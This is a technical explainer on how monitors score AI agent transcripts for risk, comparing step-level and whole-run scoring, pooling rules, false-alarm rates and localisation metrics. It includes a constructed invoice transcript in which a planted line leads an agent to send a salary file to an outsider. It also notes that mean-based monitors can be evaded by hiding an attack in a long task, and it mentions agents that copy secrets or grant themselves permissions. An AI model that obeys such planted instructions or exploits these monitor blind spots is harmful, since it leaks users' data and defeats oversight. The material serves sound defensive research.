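# Step-level and trajectory-level risk scoring of AI agent transcripts

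## Steps, transcripts and risk scores

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. For example, it might search a mailbox, run a command or open a web page, then read the result and choose its next step. The software around the model usually logs all of this, and the log of one run is called a transcript (many papers call it a trajectory or a trace). A monitor is a second program, often another language model, that reads the transcript and scores how likely it is that something harmful happened. It can score single steps, the whole run, or both. The choice affects how well the monitor distinguishes harmful runs from harmless ones, and how well it locates where a harmful run went wrong.

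A step is usually one tool call with its arguments and result. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) represents each step as four fields: the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result. Some logs omit the reasoning. A transcript begins with the user's request and may include the agent's replies to the user between tool calls. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 transcripts of this kind for testing monitors. They are short, averaging nine turns and about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes agents that may work for hours, days or even weeks, so results on benchmark transcripts may not carry over to the longest real ones.

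In symbols, *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) treats the transcript after $t$ steps as a growing list of actions and results,

$$\tau_t = ((a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_t, o_t)),$$

and the agent chooses action $a_{t+1}$ from the task and this whole list. Every tool result therefore feeds into every later decision, including results whose text came from a stranger.

A risk score can simply be an answer to a prompt. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) prompts a monitor for a suspicion score from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty that the agent did something unacceptable and 50 means no idea either way, and suggests that the monitor think of the score as a probability. The scores may not behave like probabilities, however. If a monitor gives a hundred transcripts a score of 80 and only fifty turn out to be harmful, its scores may still rank transcripts well, but a score of 80 doesn't mean an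 80% chance of harm.

How people use a score depends on when it arrives. A score that arrives before the tool call runs can be used to block the call. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier of this kind, which checks each call in the company's coding agent for destructive actions such as mass file deletion. The alternative was to ask the user to approve each call, but according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who must keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later announced that the classifier had become the default on several subscription plans.

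A score can also be used to alert a person during the run. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model reads the transcript as it grows and can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. Other monitors score the transcript afterward. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion and assigns each a category and a severity level. *PrefixGuard* (2026) compares monitoring during a run to an aircraft's cockpit alarm and review afterward to its black box. A later review can use the whole transcript, but it happens too late to prevent harm such as the agent sending a file it shouldn't have.

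### A twelve-step example

Most of the later examples involve prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in content that the agent will read, in order to redirect the agent. Attacks on tool-using agents usually take the form of indirect prompt injection, where the attacker puts the instruction in an email, a database record or a web page that the agent later fetches. Pinjari and Saint-Germain note that this works because language models don't strictly separate data from instructions. They cite one early test in which an agent running on GPT-4 followed the planted instructions in roughly a quarter of cases, and another in which attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against some models. If the agent reads the instruction but ignores it, the attacker's text stays in the transcript and no harm follows.

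In the following constructed transcript, a user asks an agent to summarise the month's invoices.

| Step | What the agent does | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the invoice folder | Six file names |
| 2 | Opens invoice 1 | A bill for office chairs |
| 3 | Opens invoice 2 | A bill for printing |
| 4 | Opens invoice 3 | A phone bill |
| 5 | Opens invoice 4 | A cleaning bill, with a line telling the reader to send the staff salary file to an outside address |
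| 6 | Searches for the salary file | The file's location |
| 7 | Adds the outside address as a recipient | Recipient saved |
| 8 | Sends the salary file to that address | Message sent |
| 9 | Opens invoice 5 | A bill for software |
| 10 | Opens invoice 6 | A bill for catering |
| 11 | Adds up the amounts | A total |
| 12 | Saves the summary | File saved |

Step 5 is the injection point, where the tool result contains the planted instruction. The agent does nothing wrong there, since the user had asked it to read invoices. Step 6 is the first unsafe step, the earliest action that serves the attacker, and steps 7 and 8 complete the attack. The agent then returns to the invoices and delivers a good summary, so someone who read only the request and the final answer would not notice the attack.

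Agents can cause harm without an attacker, though. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) studies coding agents that depart from their task on their own, for instance by copying out secrets or giving themselves extra permissions. An agent can also cause harm by omission, when it fails to do something it was obliged to do, and the transcript may then contain no offending step.

### What gets scored, what the scorer sees, how scores combine

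Papers often contrast "step-level" with "trajectory-level" monitoring. The phrase runs together three choices that a designer can make separately.

One difference between risk-scoring methods is whether they assess single steps or whole transcripts. Claude Code's classifier evaluates one tool call at a time. Li and colleagues ask for one verdict per transcript, safe or unsafe, and their benchmark has no labels for individual steps.

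Another is what the scorer can see when it gives the score, and this causes most of the confusion. In the example, a scorer that sees only step 6 sees a file search, which is routine for agents. A scorer that also sees the user's request and steps 1 to 5 can tell that nobody asked for the salary file, and can find the line in invoice 4 that prompted the search. A scorer that sees the whole run can also see that the file went to a stranger. All three produce a score for step 6, so a step score may depend on every earlier step, or even on later ones.

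Deployed systems use this freedom. According to the product's documentation, quoted in Willison's blog post *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the classifier "reviews the conversation and decides whether the action matches what you asked for". Felicia and colleagues' monitors judged step $t$ from steps 1 to $t$ only.

Earlier steps often show whether an action is dangerous. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to shut a computer down at midnight. The shutdown command is the same in both versions of the example, but in one the transcript shows a video editor running on that computer, and in the other it shows an intensive-care monitor. Some relevant context may not be in the steps at all. Pinjari and Saint-Germain give their detector the user's contact list, because forwarding a document to a colleague and forwarding it to an outsider can look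 identical in the text of the step.

A monitor can also be given a transcript with parts left out. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, ran AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that reads the user's request and the tool calls so far but none of the tool results. On the invoice transcript, it would never read the planted line, but it could still flag step 6 because the salary file has nothing to do with the request.

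Later steps can also determine how an earlier step is labeled. When a step's result contains an instruction, Pinjari and Saint-Germain use one label if the agent went on to obey it and another if the agent resisted. If the instruction arrives at step 5, the two cases can look exactly alike at that point because the agent has not reacted yet. A monitor that must decide immediately cannot reliably tell them apart, but an auditor with the finished transcript can.

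Combining step scores into a single score for the run requires a pooling rule, such as taking the highest step score or the average. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes earlier work that does this, aggregating uncertainty over the steps to estimate the risk of a task failing. A model can also read the whole transcript and give it one score, which requires no pooling.

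| Monitor | What gets a score | What the scorer sees | How scores combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier (Willison) | Each action | The conversation so far | They do not: each decision stands alone |
| Language-model judge (Felicia and colleagues) | Each step | The steps so far | The first flagged step raises the alert |
| Judges on ATBench (Li and colleagues) | The run | The whole run | Nothing to combine |
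| DriftNet (Pinjari and Saint-Germain) | The run and each step | The whole run | The model learns how to pool the steps |

OpenAI argues that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome the user would never have approved. This is a good argument against judging steps in isolation, but a much weaker one against step scores in general, since a step scorer that reads everything up to the current action has most of the context OpenAI is asking for.

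### Detection and localisation

Detection means telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, and localisation means naming the step or steps at which a harmful transcript went wrong. In the example, detection should raise an alert on the run, and localisation should return step 5, step 6, or steps 6 to 8, depending on what one wants to find. An operator cleaning up afterwards wants all three answers, because the injection point identifies invoice 4 as a source to distrust, and the span shows a recipient to delete and a leaked file to deal with.

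A monitor can do either task without the other. Suppose a monitor has a crude rule that flags opening several financial documents in a row, and the rule fires at step 3. The transcript is harmful, so the alert counts as a correct detection. But the document opened at step 3 is an ordinary printing bill, so the alert doesn't show the reviewer where the harm is.

Now suppose a different monitor scores step 8 at 0.4 and every other step below 0.1, with an alert threshold of 0.5. The step where the file leaves gets the highest score, but the monitor raises no alert. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch this transcript. But if many harmless transcripts also contain a step scored 0.4, such as an agent sending a quote to a new client, the lower threshold would also cause many false alarms.

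Felicia and colleagues observed the first kind of failure when they tested a guard built from 847 text patterns on 108 transcripts of agents going rogue. The guard flagged 86% of the transcripts, but only 23% of those alerts came at the first rogue step or within the next three steps, compared with 24% for alerts placed at random. On average, it fired five steps too early, on harmless code. It missed few rogue runs, but it also flagged 78% of the matching clean transcripts.

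Li and colleagues found a related gap in a far more capable monitor. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe transcripts in their benchmark, but it picked the right source of risk from eight categories for only 34% of them. Picking a category is not quite the same as localising the risk, but the result shows again that detecting a problem can be much easier than identifying what went wrong.

### How to read the detection numbers

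A score triggers an alert when it reaches a chosen threshold. Abbasi and colleagues set theirs so that a detector flagged 80% of the attacked transcripts in its training data. One of their detectors was a logistic regression over tool counts and simple features of behaviour. It flagged 77% of the attacked transcripts in new data.

That 77% is the detector's recall, the share of harmful transcripts that it flags. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, was 19%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it, and a monitor that flags every transcript has perfect recall, so recall means little on its own.

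Precision is the share of alerts that are true, and it depends on how common harmful transcripts are. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful transcripts,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

If 20 of 1,000 transcripts are attacked, the detector catches about 15 of them and also flags about 188 of the 980 harmless ones. The reviewer gets about 203 alerts, more than nine in ten of them false. Abbasi and colleagues put the precision at 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Their test set was half attacks, and at that mix the same detector, with the same two rates, has a precision of about 0.80.

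Precision also depends on the kind of harmless transcripts in the mix. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless transcripts but 39% of hard negatives, which are harmless transcripts that look suspicious. With 2% of transcripts attacked, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless ones were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful transcript scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing monitors because it needs no threshold, but it does not depend on how rare attacks are. The logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.879 whether attacks make up half of the transcripts or one in a thousand, but at one in a thousand its precision is 0.004.

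Better monitors have higher precision, but it still falls when rogue transcripts are rarer. The language-model judge that Felicia and colleagues tested had a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. They calculate that this gives a precision of 0.60 when 8.1% of transcripts are rogue. At 2%, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.26.

All of these measures can be applied to either steps or transcripts, and their meaning depends on which is counted. The invoice run is one harmful transcript with three harmful steps and nine others. If a monitor flags only step 8, its recall on this run is 1 when counting transcripts and 1/3 when counting steps.

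## Combining step scores by maximum, mean, sum and noisy-or: four example transcripts

Suppose a monitor has given each of the $T$ steps in a transcript a score between 0 and 1, written $s_1, \dots, s_T$. Four common pooling rules turn these scores into one number without fitting anything to data:

$$\text{maximum} = \max_t s_t \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

$$\text{sum} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t \qquad \text{noisy-or} = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - s_t)$$

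Noisy-or treats each step score $s_t$ as the probability that step $t$ is harmful, and computes the probability that at least one step is harmful. Step $t$ is harmless with probability $1 - s_t$. If the steps are independent, the product of these probabilities is the probability that every step is harmless. Subtracting that product from 1 gives the noisy-or score, $1 - \prod_t (1 - s_t)$.

The table applies the rules to four constructed transcripts. In A, the agent takes one blatantly harmful action during ordinary work. In B, the harm is spread over six mildly odd steps. C is a harmless run with one step that looks suspicious, and D is a long, uneventful, harmless run.

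| Transcript | Step scores | Maximum | Mean | Sum | Noisy-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | Nine at 0.05, one at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.135 | 1.35 | 0.937 |
| B (harmful) | Six at 0.25, four at 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.70 | 0.855 |
| C (harmless) | Nine at 0.05, one at 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.085 | 0.85 | 0.622 |
| D (harmless) | Sixty at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.954 |

For example, the noisy-or score of A is $1 - 0.95^9 \times 0.10 = 0.937$.

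A useful rule would score A and B higher than C and D, so that a single threshold could catch both harmful runs without a false alarm. Only the mean does this for these four transcripts, and it fails if the harmful runs are longer.

### Maximum

The maximum gives B 0.25 and C 0.40, so any threshold low enough to catch B also flags C. B would get the same score if it had one suspicious step instead of six. But the maximum catches A easily, and A would still score 0.90 if the agent had taken a thousand ordinary steps around the bad one.

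The maximum rule suits cases where one bad step is enough to spoil a run. *AdaRubric* (2026), which grades agents step by step, offers a weighted mean, a geometric mean and the lowest step score as ways to combine grades. It recommends the lowest score for safety-critical tasks. Since higher grades are better there, taking the lowest safety score is equivalent to taking the highest risk score. If a step has safety score $g_t$ and risk $s_t = 1 - g_t$, then $1 - \min_t g_t = \max_t s_t$.

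*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimum to decide whether an agent may make a call that changes something, such as a booking. Before the call runs, the program looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it and gives each undo step a reversibility score from 0 to 1. The sequence gets the lowest of these scores, so a single irreversible step brings its score to zero. The program refuses the call if the sequence scores below 0.80 or if it finds no complete way to undo the action. When an irreversible step brings the score to zero, the program reports that step as the reason.

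With the check, average task reward rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and task domain that Kang and colleagues tested. For gpt-oss-120B on retail tasks, it fell from 0.455 to 0.213. They caution that task reward does not directly measure how much harm the check prevented.

### Mean

The mean rises with the number of steps that contain evidence, so B ranks first. But ordinary steps dilute the evidence. Fifty more steps at 0.05 would lower A's mean from 0.135 to 0.064 and B's to 0.07, both below harmless C's 0.085.

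Suppose $k$ of the $T$ steps score $h$ and the rest score a background level $b$. Then

$$\text{mean} = b + \frac{k}{T}(h - b).$$

The fraction $k/T$ is the signal density, the share of steps that carry evidence of harm. In transcript A it is 1/10, so the single bad step raises the mean by only 0.085. If the transcript had sixty steps and the same single bad step, the increase would be 0.014. An attacker who knows that a monitor uses the mean could therefore hide the attack in a long, ordinary task.

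The geometric mean has a similar weakness. Subtracting the geometric mean of the chances $1 - s_t$ from 1 gives 0.24 for A, 0.18 for B, 0.09 for C and 0.05 for D, which is the right order. But with fifty more ordinary steps, A's score would drop to 0.085, just below C's.

### Sum and noisy-or

The sum and noisy-or don't dilute evidence, but both put D first. D has nothing suspicious in it except its length.

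The two rules go wrong in the same way because noisy-or is a sum in disguise:

$$-\ln(1 - \text{noisy-or}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln(1 - s_t).$$

Noisy-or therefore ranks transcripts by a sum that gives extra weight to high scores. A step scored 0.90 counts as much as 45 steps scored 0.05, compared with 18 under the plain sum. This helps A, but a harmless run made entirely of steps scored 0.05 still overtakes C at 19 steps, B at 38 and A at 54.

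The arithmetic is correct. If each step in D really had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, about 95% of such runs would contain a harmful step. But a monitor's score of 0.05 often means only that it found nothing of interest. For noisy-or to give a sixty-step run a 2% chance of harm, each step would need a score of about 0.0003. A monitor that scores in whole percentages can't give that score, and sixty steps at 0.01 produce a noisy-or of 0.45.

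The independence assumption can also fail. Suppose all six scores of 0.25 in B reflect the same doubt, such as whether the user had permission to run a security test. If the user did, all six steps are fine, and noisy-or has counted one doubt six times. Even when every step score is an accurate probability, the scores alone show only that the chance of at least one harmful step lies between the maximum and the sum (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1). For B, that range is 0.25 to 1, and noisy-or gives 0.855 because it assumes independence.

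### How false alarms grow with length

Many monitors flag a run as soon as any step's score crosses a threshold. This is equivalent to applying the maximum rule, since at least one score crosses the threshold exactly when the highest score does.

D makes the maximum look immune to length because all its steps have the same score. Real scores vary, and a longer run gives the monitor more chances to make a mistake. Let $p$ be the chance that it flags a harmless step. A harmless run avoids a false alarm only if the monitor flags none of its $T$ steps. If the steps are independent, this has probability $(1-p)^T$, so

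$$\text{chance of a false alarm on the run} = 1 - (1-p)^T.$$

If a monitor flags each harmless step independently with probability $p = 1\%$, the chance that it flags at least one step in a harmless run is 9.6% for ten steps, 39.5% for fifty and 86.6% for two hundred. To keep that chance at 5% for fifty-step runs, the monitor could flag only about one harmless step in a thousand.

Dependence between steps changes how many runs get a false alarm. At $p = 1\%$ and fifty steps, the monitor averages 0.5 false flags per run whether or not the steps are independent. The share of runs with a false alarm can range from 1%, if the monitor always flags either every step of a run or none, to 50%, if it never flags more than one step in the same run. Flags usually cluster, because whatever makes one step of a run look suspicious tends to affect other steps too, so the formula that assumes independence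 often overestimates this share.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured the gap. An operator told one agent to protect a secret, and another agent repeatedly pressed it to reveal the secret. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, scored each of the first agent's model calls before the agent wrote any output. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in benign control runs. Runs in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls, and for that length the independent formula predicts a false alarm in 69% of runs. The actual rate was 59%, roughly what 17 independent calls would give, so clustering lowered the rate by only 10 percentage points.

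At that threshold, the probe caught 82% of the leaking calls made by one model, Qwen3-32B. Raghav then raised the threshold until only about 5% of refusing runs had a false alarm, and the probe caught 26% of leaking runs by the first leak. Raghav chose this stricter threshold on the test runs to illustrate the trade-off. A threshold chosen on the training runs flagged 29% of the refusing test runs instead of the intended 5%.

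A higher threshold is also less useful when false and true alarms have similar scores. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found this overlap in four combinations of dataset and monitor, where 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were on safe transcripts. Raising the threshold would have removed many true alarms along with the false ones.

### Compromises between one peak and the whole run

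One compromise is to average only the $k$ highest step scores. This top-$k$ mean equals the maximum when $k = 1$ and the ordinary mean when $k = T$. With $k = 3$, it gives 0.333 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.167 for C and 0.05 for D, so a threshold of 0.2 separates the harmful runs from the harmless ones. Adding fifty ordinary steps to A doesn't change its score. But $k = 3$ was chosen knowing which runs were harmful, and a harmless run with three steps at 0.30 would rank above B. Longer runs are also more likely to contain three high scores by chance.

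Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, use a smoother compromise for finding errors in mathematical reasoning. They take a weighted average in which higher scores get more weight:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t s_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{s_j/\alpha}}.$$

The rule approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ approaches zero and the mean as $\alpha$ becomes very large. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it still ranks C above B (0.33 against 0.23). At $\alpha = 0.5$ it puts the four transcripts in the right order, with scores of 0.37, 0.19, 0.11 and 0.05. Attention pooling, which a later section covers, learns its weights from data instead of computing them from the step scores.

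The position of a step may matter too. *GRUET* (2026), which scores how uncertain an agent is at each turn, compares averaging the scores from all turns with averaging only those from the first or last part of a run, or only the highest scores.

A monitor that works during a run can use a moving average, which gives recent steps more weight than old ones. *DreamGuard* (2026) updates its average after each step as

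$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)s_t,$$

where $\beta$ sets how slowly old evidence fades. It also keeps a plain average over a window of recent steps, and a separate score for actions that may cause harm immediately.

If $\beta = 0.8$ and the average starts at the background level of 0.05, it peaks at 0.22 for A and 0.12 for C. For B, it peaks at 0.20 if the six suspicious steps are consecutive. If ten steps separate each from the next, the peak is below 0.10 because the average falls back toward the background level between them. DART, also covered later, instead adds up small shifts over the whole transcript.

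Another remedy is to set different thresholds for different lengths. A sum of 3.00 is alarming for a ten-step run but normal for a sixty-step run that scores 0.05 at every step. Comparing each run only with harmless runs of similar length removes D's unfair disadvantage. It also makes the sum and the mean rank runs the same way, since dividing every sum by the same $T$ leaves the ranking unchanged.

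Summing doesn't remove dilution completely, though. Suppose the scores of harmless steps vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their sum has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.16 for ten steps and 0.39 for sixty. A's bad step adds 0.85 to the total, which is more than five standard deviations in a ten-step run but only about two in a sixty-step run.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets a threshold without assuming that steps are independent. It takes runs known to be good, records each run's highest score, and chooses a threshold near the top of that list. These maxima already reflect repeated checking, clustered scores and the mix of run lengths. The procedure guarantees, with high probability, a limit on the false-alarm rate. For example, to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of good runs will cause a false alarm, you need at least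 59 good runs. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest score in the list.

The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the old ones, and it covers only the average over harmless runs. Suppose half of the harmless runs have ten steps and half have a hundred, and the monitor flags one harmless step in a thousand. If steps are independent, about 1% of the short runs and 9.5% of the long ones get a false alarm, for an average near 5%. Separate thresholds for short and long runs would even out these rates, but each group would need enough harmless runs to set its threshold. A live monitor would also have to set its threshold by the number of steps so far, because the run's final length isn't known yet.

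### Comparisons on real transcripts

The best rule on real data depends on how the evidence is spread across steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares several rules for detecting runs in which an agent fails its task without any visible error. Each step's score measures how far the model's internal activations are from those in successful runs. The table gives each rule's AUROC on some of the paper's datasets.

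| Runs | Maximum | Mean | Top-3 mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, airline and retail (165 runs) | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.710 |
| Customer service, user simulated by an open model (150) | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.725 | 0.596 |
| School mathematics, Qwen-7B (1,319) | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| School mathematics, Qwen-32B (300) | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.656 |

Naagarajan and Streif explain the pattern much as A and B would suggest. In customer service, the agent often fails at a single step where it gives up, which favours the maximum. In mathematics, a wrong answer tends to mildly disturb several steps, which favours an average. They had chosen the maximum in advance and kept it for their main results, although it was best or tied for best on only 3 of their 13 datasets.

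Run length complicates such comparisons. In the airline tasks, failing runs tended to be longer, and transcript length alone gave an AUROC of 0.740. In the retail tasks it gave 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. When Naagarajan and Streif adjusted for length, the AUROC of their maximum-based detector fell from 0.787 to 0.679. Sums and noisy-or depend on length even more directly, so they can score well on a benchmark just because its harmful runs are longer.

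Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tried to predict whether an agent would complete its task from the probabilities the model had assigned to its own actions. They found that the choice of rule could reverse a ranking. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the mean over turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, while the first turn alone gave 0.228, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

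No rule was reliable across tasks either. Scoring a run by its least confident turn, the counterpart of taking its riskiest step, gave gpt-4o-mini an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks with one of the confidence scores. The telecom figure is uncertain because only 12 of those runs succeeded, but Bouchard and Chauhan saw similar swings throughout their results and advise validating the rule for each model and domain. Both studies concern failed tasks, not harmful actions, so they are better evidence that the choice of rule matters than for any particular rule.

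### What remains for localisation

If a monitor scores the steps before pooling them, the step scores remain available, so someone who gets an alert on A can look for the step at 0.90. The pooling rule need not be the maximum. Jia and colleagues likewise make a separate prediction at each step before combining the predictions.

However, the scores don't always single out one step. In B, six steps tie at 0.25, so picking the highest-scoring step returns an arbitrary one of them. A second threshold for steps, say 0.20, would return all six. In D, each step contributes one sixtieth of the total, so a reviewer can't tell from the high noisy-or score which step to read first.

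Other monitors combine the steps before scoring. They represent each step as a long list of numbers, average the lists and feed the result to a classifier, which gives one score for the run. Naagarajan and Streif trained such a classifier for comparison, and it had an AUROC of 0.793, against 0.842 for their maximum-based method on the same runs, though they had only 21 successful runs to train it on.

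Averaging the steps before classifying them produces no step scores. Many different sets of steps have the same average, so the average doesn't show which step was unusual. If the classifier is linear and the original lists are kept, its output can still be split into a contribution from each step. But training didn't require these contributions to identify the bad step, and a nonlinear classifier's output generally can't be split exactly this way.

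### ToolChain-CRC: a noisy-or score with a calibrated threshold

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) combines step risk scores with noisy-or to decide whether to accept an agent's run. The agents retrieve documents, sometimes call a tool and then answer a question. Each step's score is based on signals such as low retrieval confidence or a tool error. If the combined score is no higher than a threshold $\lambda$, the system accepts the run. Otherwise it intervenes, for instance by retrieving again or asking a person.

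They set $\lambda$ by conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses past cases to limit an average loss. First, auditors or automatic checks determine which of $n$ past runs failed at any step. In the simplest case, a run's loss $L_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if the system would accept it and it failed, and 0 otherwise. The method then chooses the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

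where $\alpha$ is the target. With 99 past runs and a target of 0.08, the threshold may let through at most seven failures.

The theorem guarantees that the expected loss on a new run is at most $\alpha$, apart from a small error from trying only a finite list of thresholds. It assumes the past runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, because the method treats each run as a single unit. The step scores also don't have to be accurate probabilities.

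A poor ranking doesn't break the guarantee, but it makes the system less useful. Under noisy-or, A, B and C all score lower than D, so a system that accepts D must also accept them. It can stay safe by stopping D, but that interrupts a harmless run.

Opoku and Banahene also prove that limiting visible errors in the final answer is not enough to limit failures earlier in the run. Let $A$, $V$ and $U$ each be 1 or 0, for whether the system accepts the run, whether the final answer is visibly wrong and whether an earlier step failed. The share of all runs that the system accepts despite a failure is

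$$\mathbb{E}[AV] + \mathbb{E}[A(1-V)U].$$

Checking final answers can limit the first term but not the second, which consists of runs with a good final answer and a failure that doesn't show in it. The invoice transcript is an example, since the agent delivered a good summary after sending out the salary file. If 2% of all runs are accepted with a bad answer and another 6% are accepted with a good answer after a bad step, checking final answers would reveal only a quarter of the accepted failures.

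The ToolChain-CRC experiments set a target loss of 0.08 and then made retrieval and tool use harder partway through. In a test on public question-answering data, a threshold based only on the final answer had a loss of 0.317 after the change. ToolChain-CRC reduced the loss to about zero, but so did a noisy-or threshold with no adjustment for the change. A check on retrieval alone reduced it to 0.001.

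The hardest test used a running agent with real retrieval and simple deterministic tools. The final-answer check had a loss of 0.355, and the unadjusted noisy-or threshold had 0.229. ToolChain-CRC, which gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones, had a loss of 0.055. It intervened on 86.4% of tasks, compared with 56.4% for the final-answer check.

The loss of 0.055 means that the system accepted failed runs on 5.5% of all tasks. Since it accepted only 13.6% of tasks, about 40% of the runs it accepted were failures. That is still much better than the 81% implied by the final-answer check's figures, but a user who sees an accepted answer might wrongly expect a failure rate below 8%.

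The exact guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. Opoku and Banahene give an approximate bound for that case, with an extra term for how much the new runs differ from the old ones. In one test, their estimated margin for drift and limited data had a median of 0.675, more than eight times the target. The measured loss was 0.003, but the system intervened on 97.7% of runs.

These results support checking the intermediate steps, but they provide much less evidence about noisy-or, because none of the experiments compares it with the maximum or the mean. In the first simulation, each run had only three places where it could fail, so the problem with D could hardly arise.

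## Measuring whether a score finds the right step: one example transcript

In the invoice transcript, the agent serves the attacker at steps 6, 7 and 8. Suppose four detectors read all twelve steps. The first flags only step 5, where the planted line arrives, and the second flags only step 6. The third reacts late and flags steps 7, 8 and 9, and the fourth is overcautious and flags every step. Which detector did best depends on the measure.

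Let $H$ be the set of truly harmful steps and $F$ the set that a detector flags. Most measures of localisation count the steps in these sets:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap H|}{|F|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap H|}{|H|}$$

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|F \cap H|}{|F \cup H|}$$

Precision and recall now count steps instead of transcripts, and F1 is high only when both are high. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of steps that are both flagged and harmful divided by the number that are flagged, harmful, or both. The table also compares the earliest flagged step, taken as the detector's estimate of where the harm began, with step 6.

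| Flagged steps | Earliest flag is step 6 | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Earliest flag within three steps of step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {5} | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| {6} | Yes | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Yes |
| {7, 8, 9} | No | 0.67 | 0.67 | **0.67** | **0.50** | Yes |
| All twelve | No | 0.25 | **1** | 0.40 | 0.25 | No |

Only {6} correctly identifies the first unsafe step. But {7, 8, 9} has the best F1 and IoU because it covers more of the attack, though it includes one false flag. Flagging every step gives the highest recall but doesn't help the reviewer see which steps are unsafe.

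The detector that flags step 5 scores zero on overlap, but it would be the only one with a perfect score if the target were the injection point. Researchers disagree about which step should count as the right answer, as discussed in a later section.

F1 and IoU always rank detectors the same way on a single transcript, since $\text{F1} = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$. But their averages over several transcripts can rank detectors differently. A detector with an IoU of 1 on one transcript and 0 on another averages 0.50 on both measures. A detector with an IoU of 0.40 on both transcripts has a lower mean IoU (0.40) but a higher mean F1 (0.57).

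Exact-set match is a stricter measure that requires $F = H$. All four detectors fail it. Pinjari and Saint-Germain use exact match for the injection point and IoU for the steps that serve the attacker, because a detector can always miss the start by one step and still have a good F1. For example, if an attack runs for twenty steps and the detector starts flagging one step late, its F1 is still 0.97.

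Pooling steps across transcripts can also hide failures. *SCOPE* (2026), which trains agents using labels for their mistaken steps, reports both a micro-F1, which pools the counts from all transcripts before computing F1, and a macro-F1, which computes F1 for each transcript and then averages. Suppose a detector finds all 17 harmful steps in one transcript, misses the single harmful step in each of three others, and raises no false flags. Its micro-F1 is 0.92 and its macro-F1 is 0.25. The choice between them depends on whether one cares about steps or incidents.

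### Allowing a near miss

Exact-match measures can be too harsh. A reviewer sent to step 7 will probably look at step 6 as well, and two careful people may label the same error a step apart. Many papers therefore accept an answer within a few steps of the label.

F1 depends on the rule for matching flagged steps to harmful ones. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) matches a flagged step to a harmful one if they are at most three steps apart, and each flag can match only once. Under this rule, {7, 8, 9} gets a perfect F1 on the invoice transcript, while {5} and {6} both get 0.50. But {9, 10, 11}, where the agent opens two ordinary invoices and adds up the amounts, would also get a perfect F1, because each of those steps is exactly three after a harmful one.

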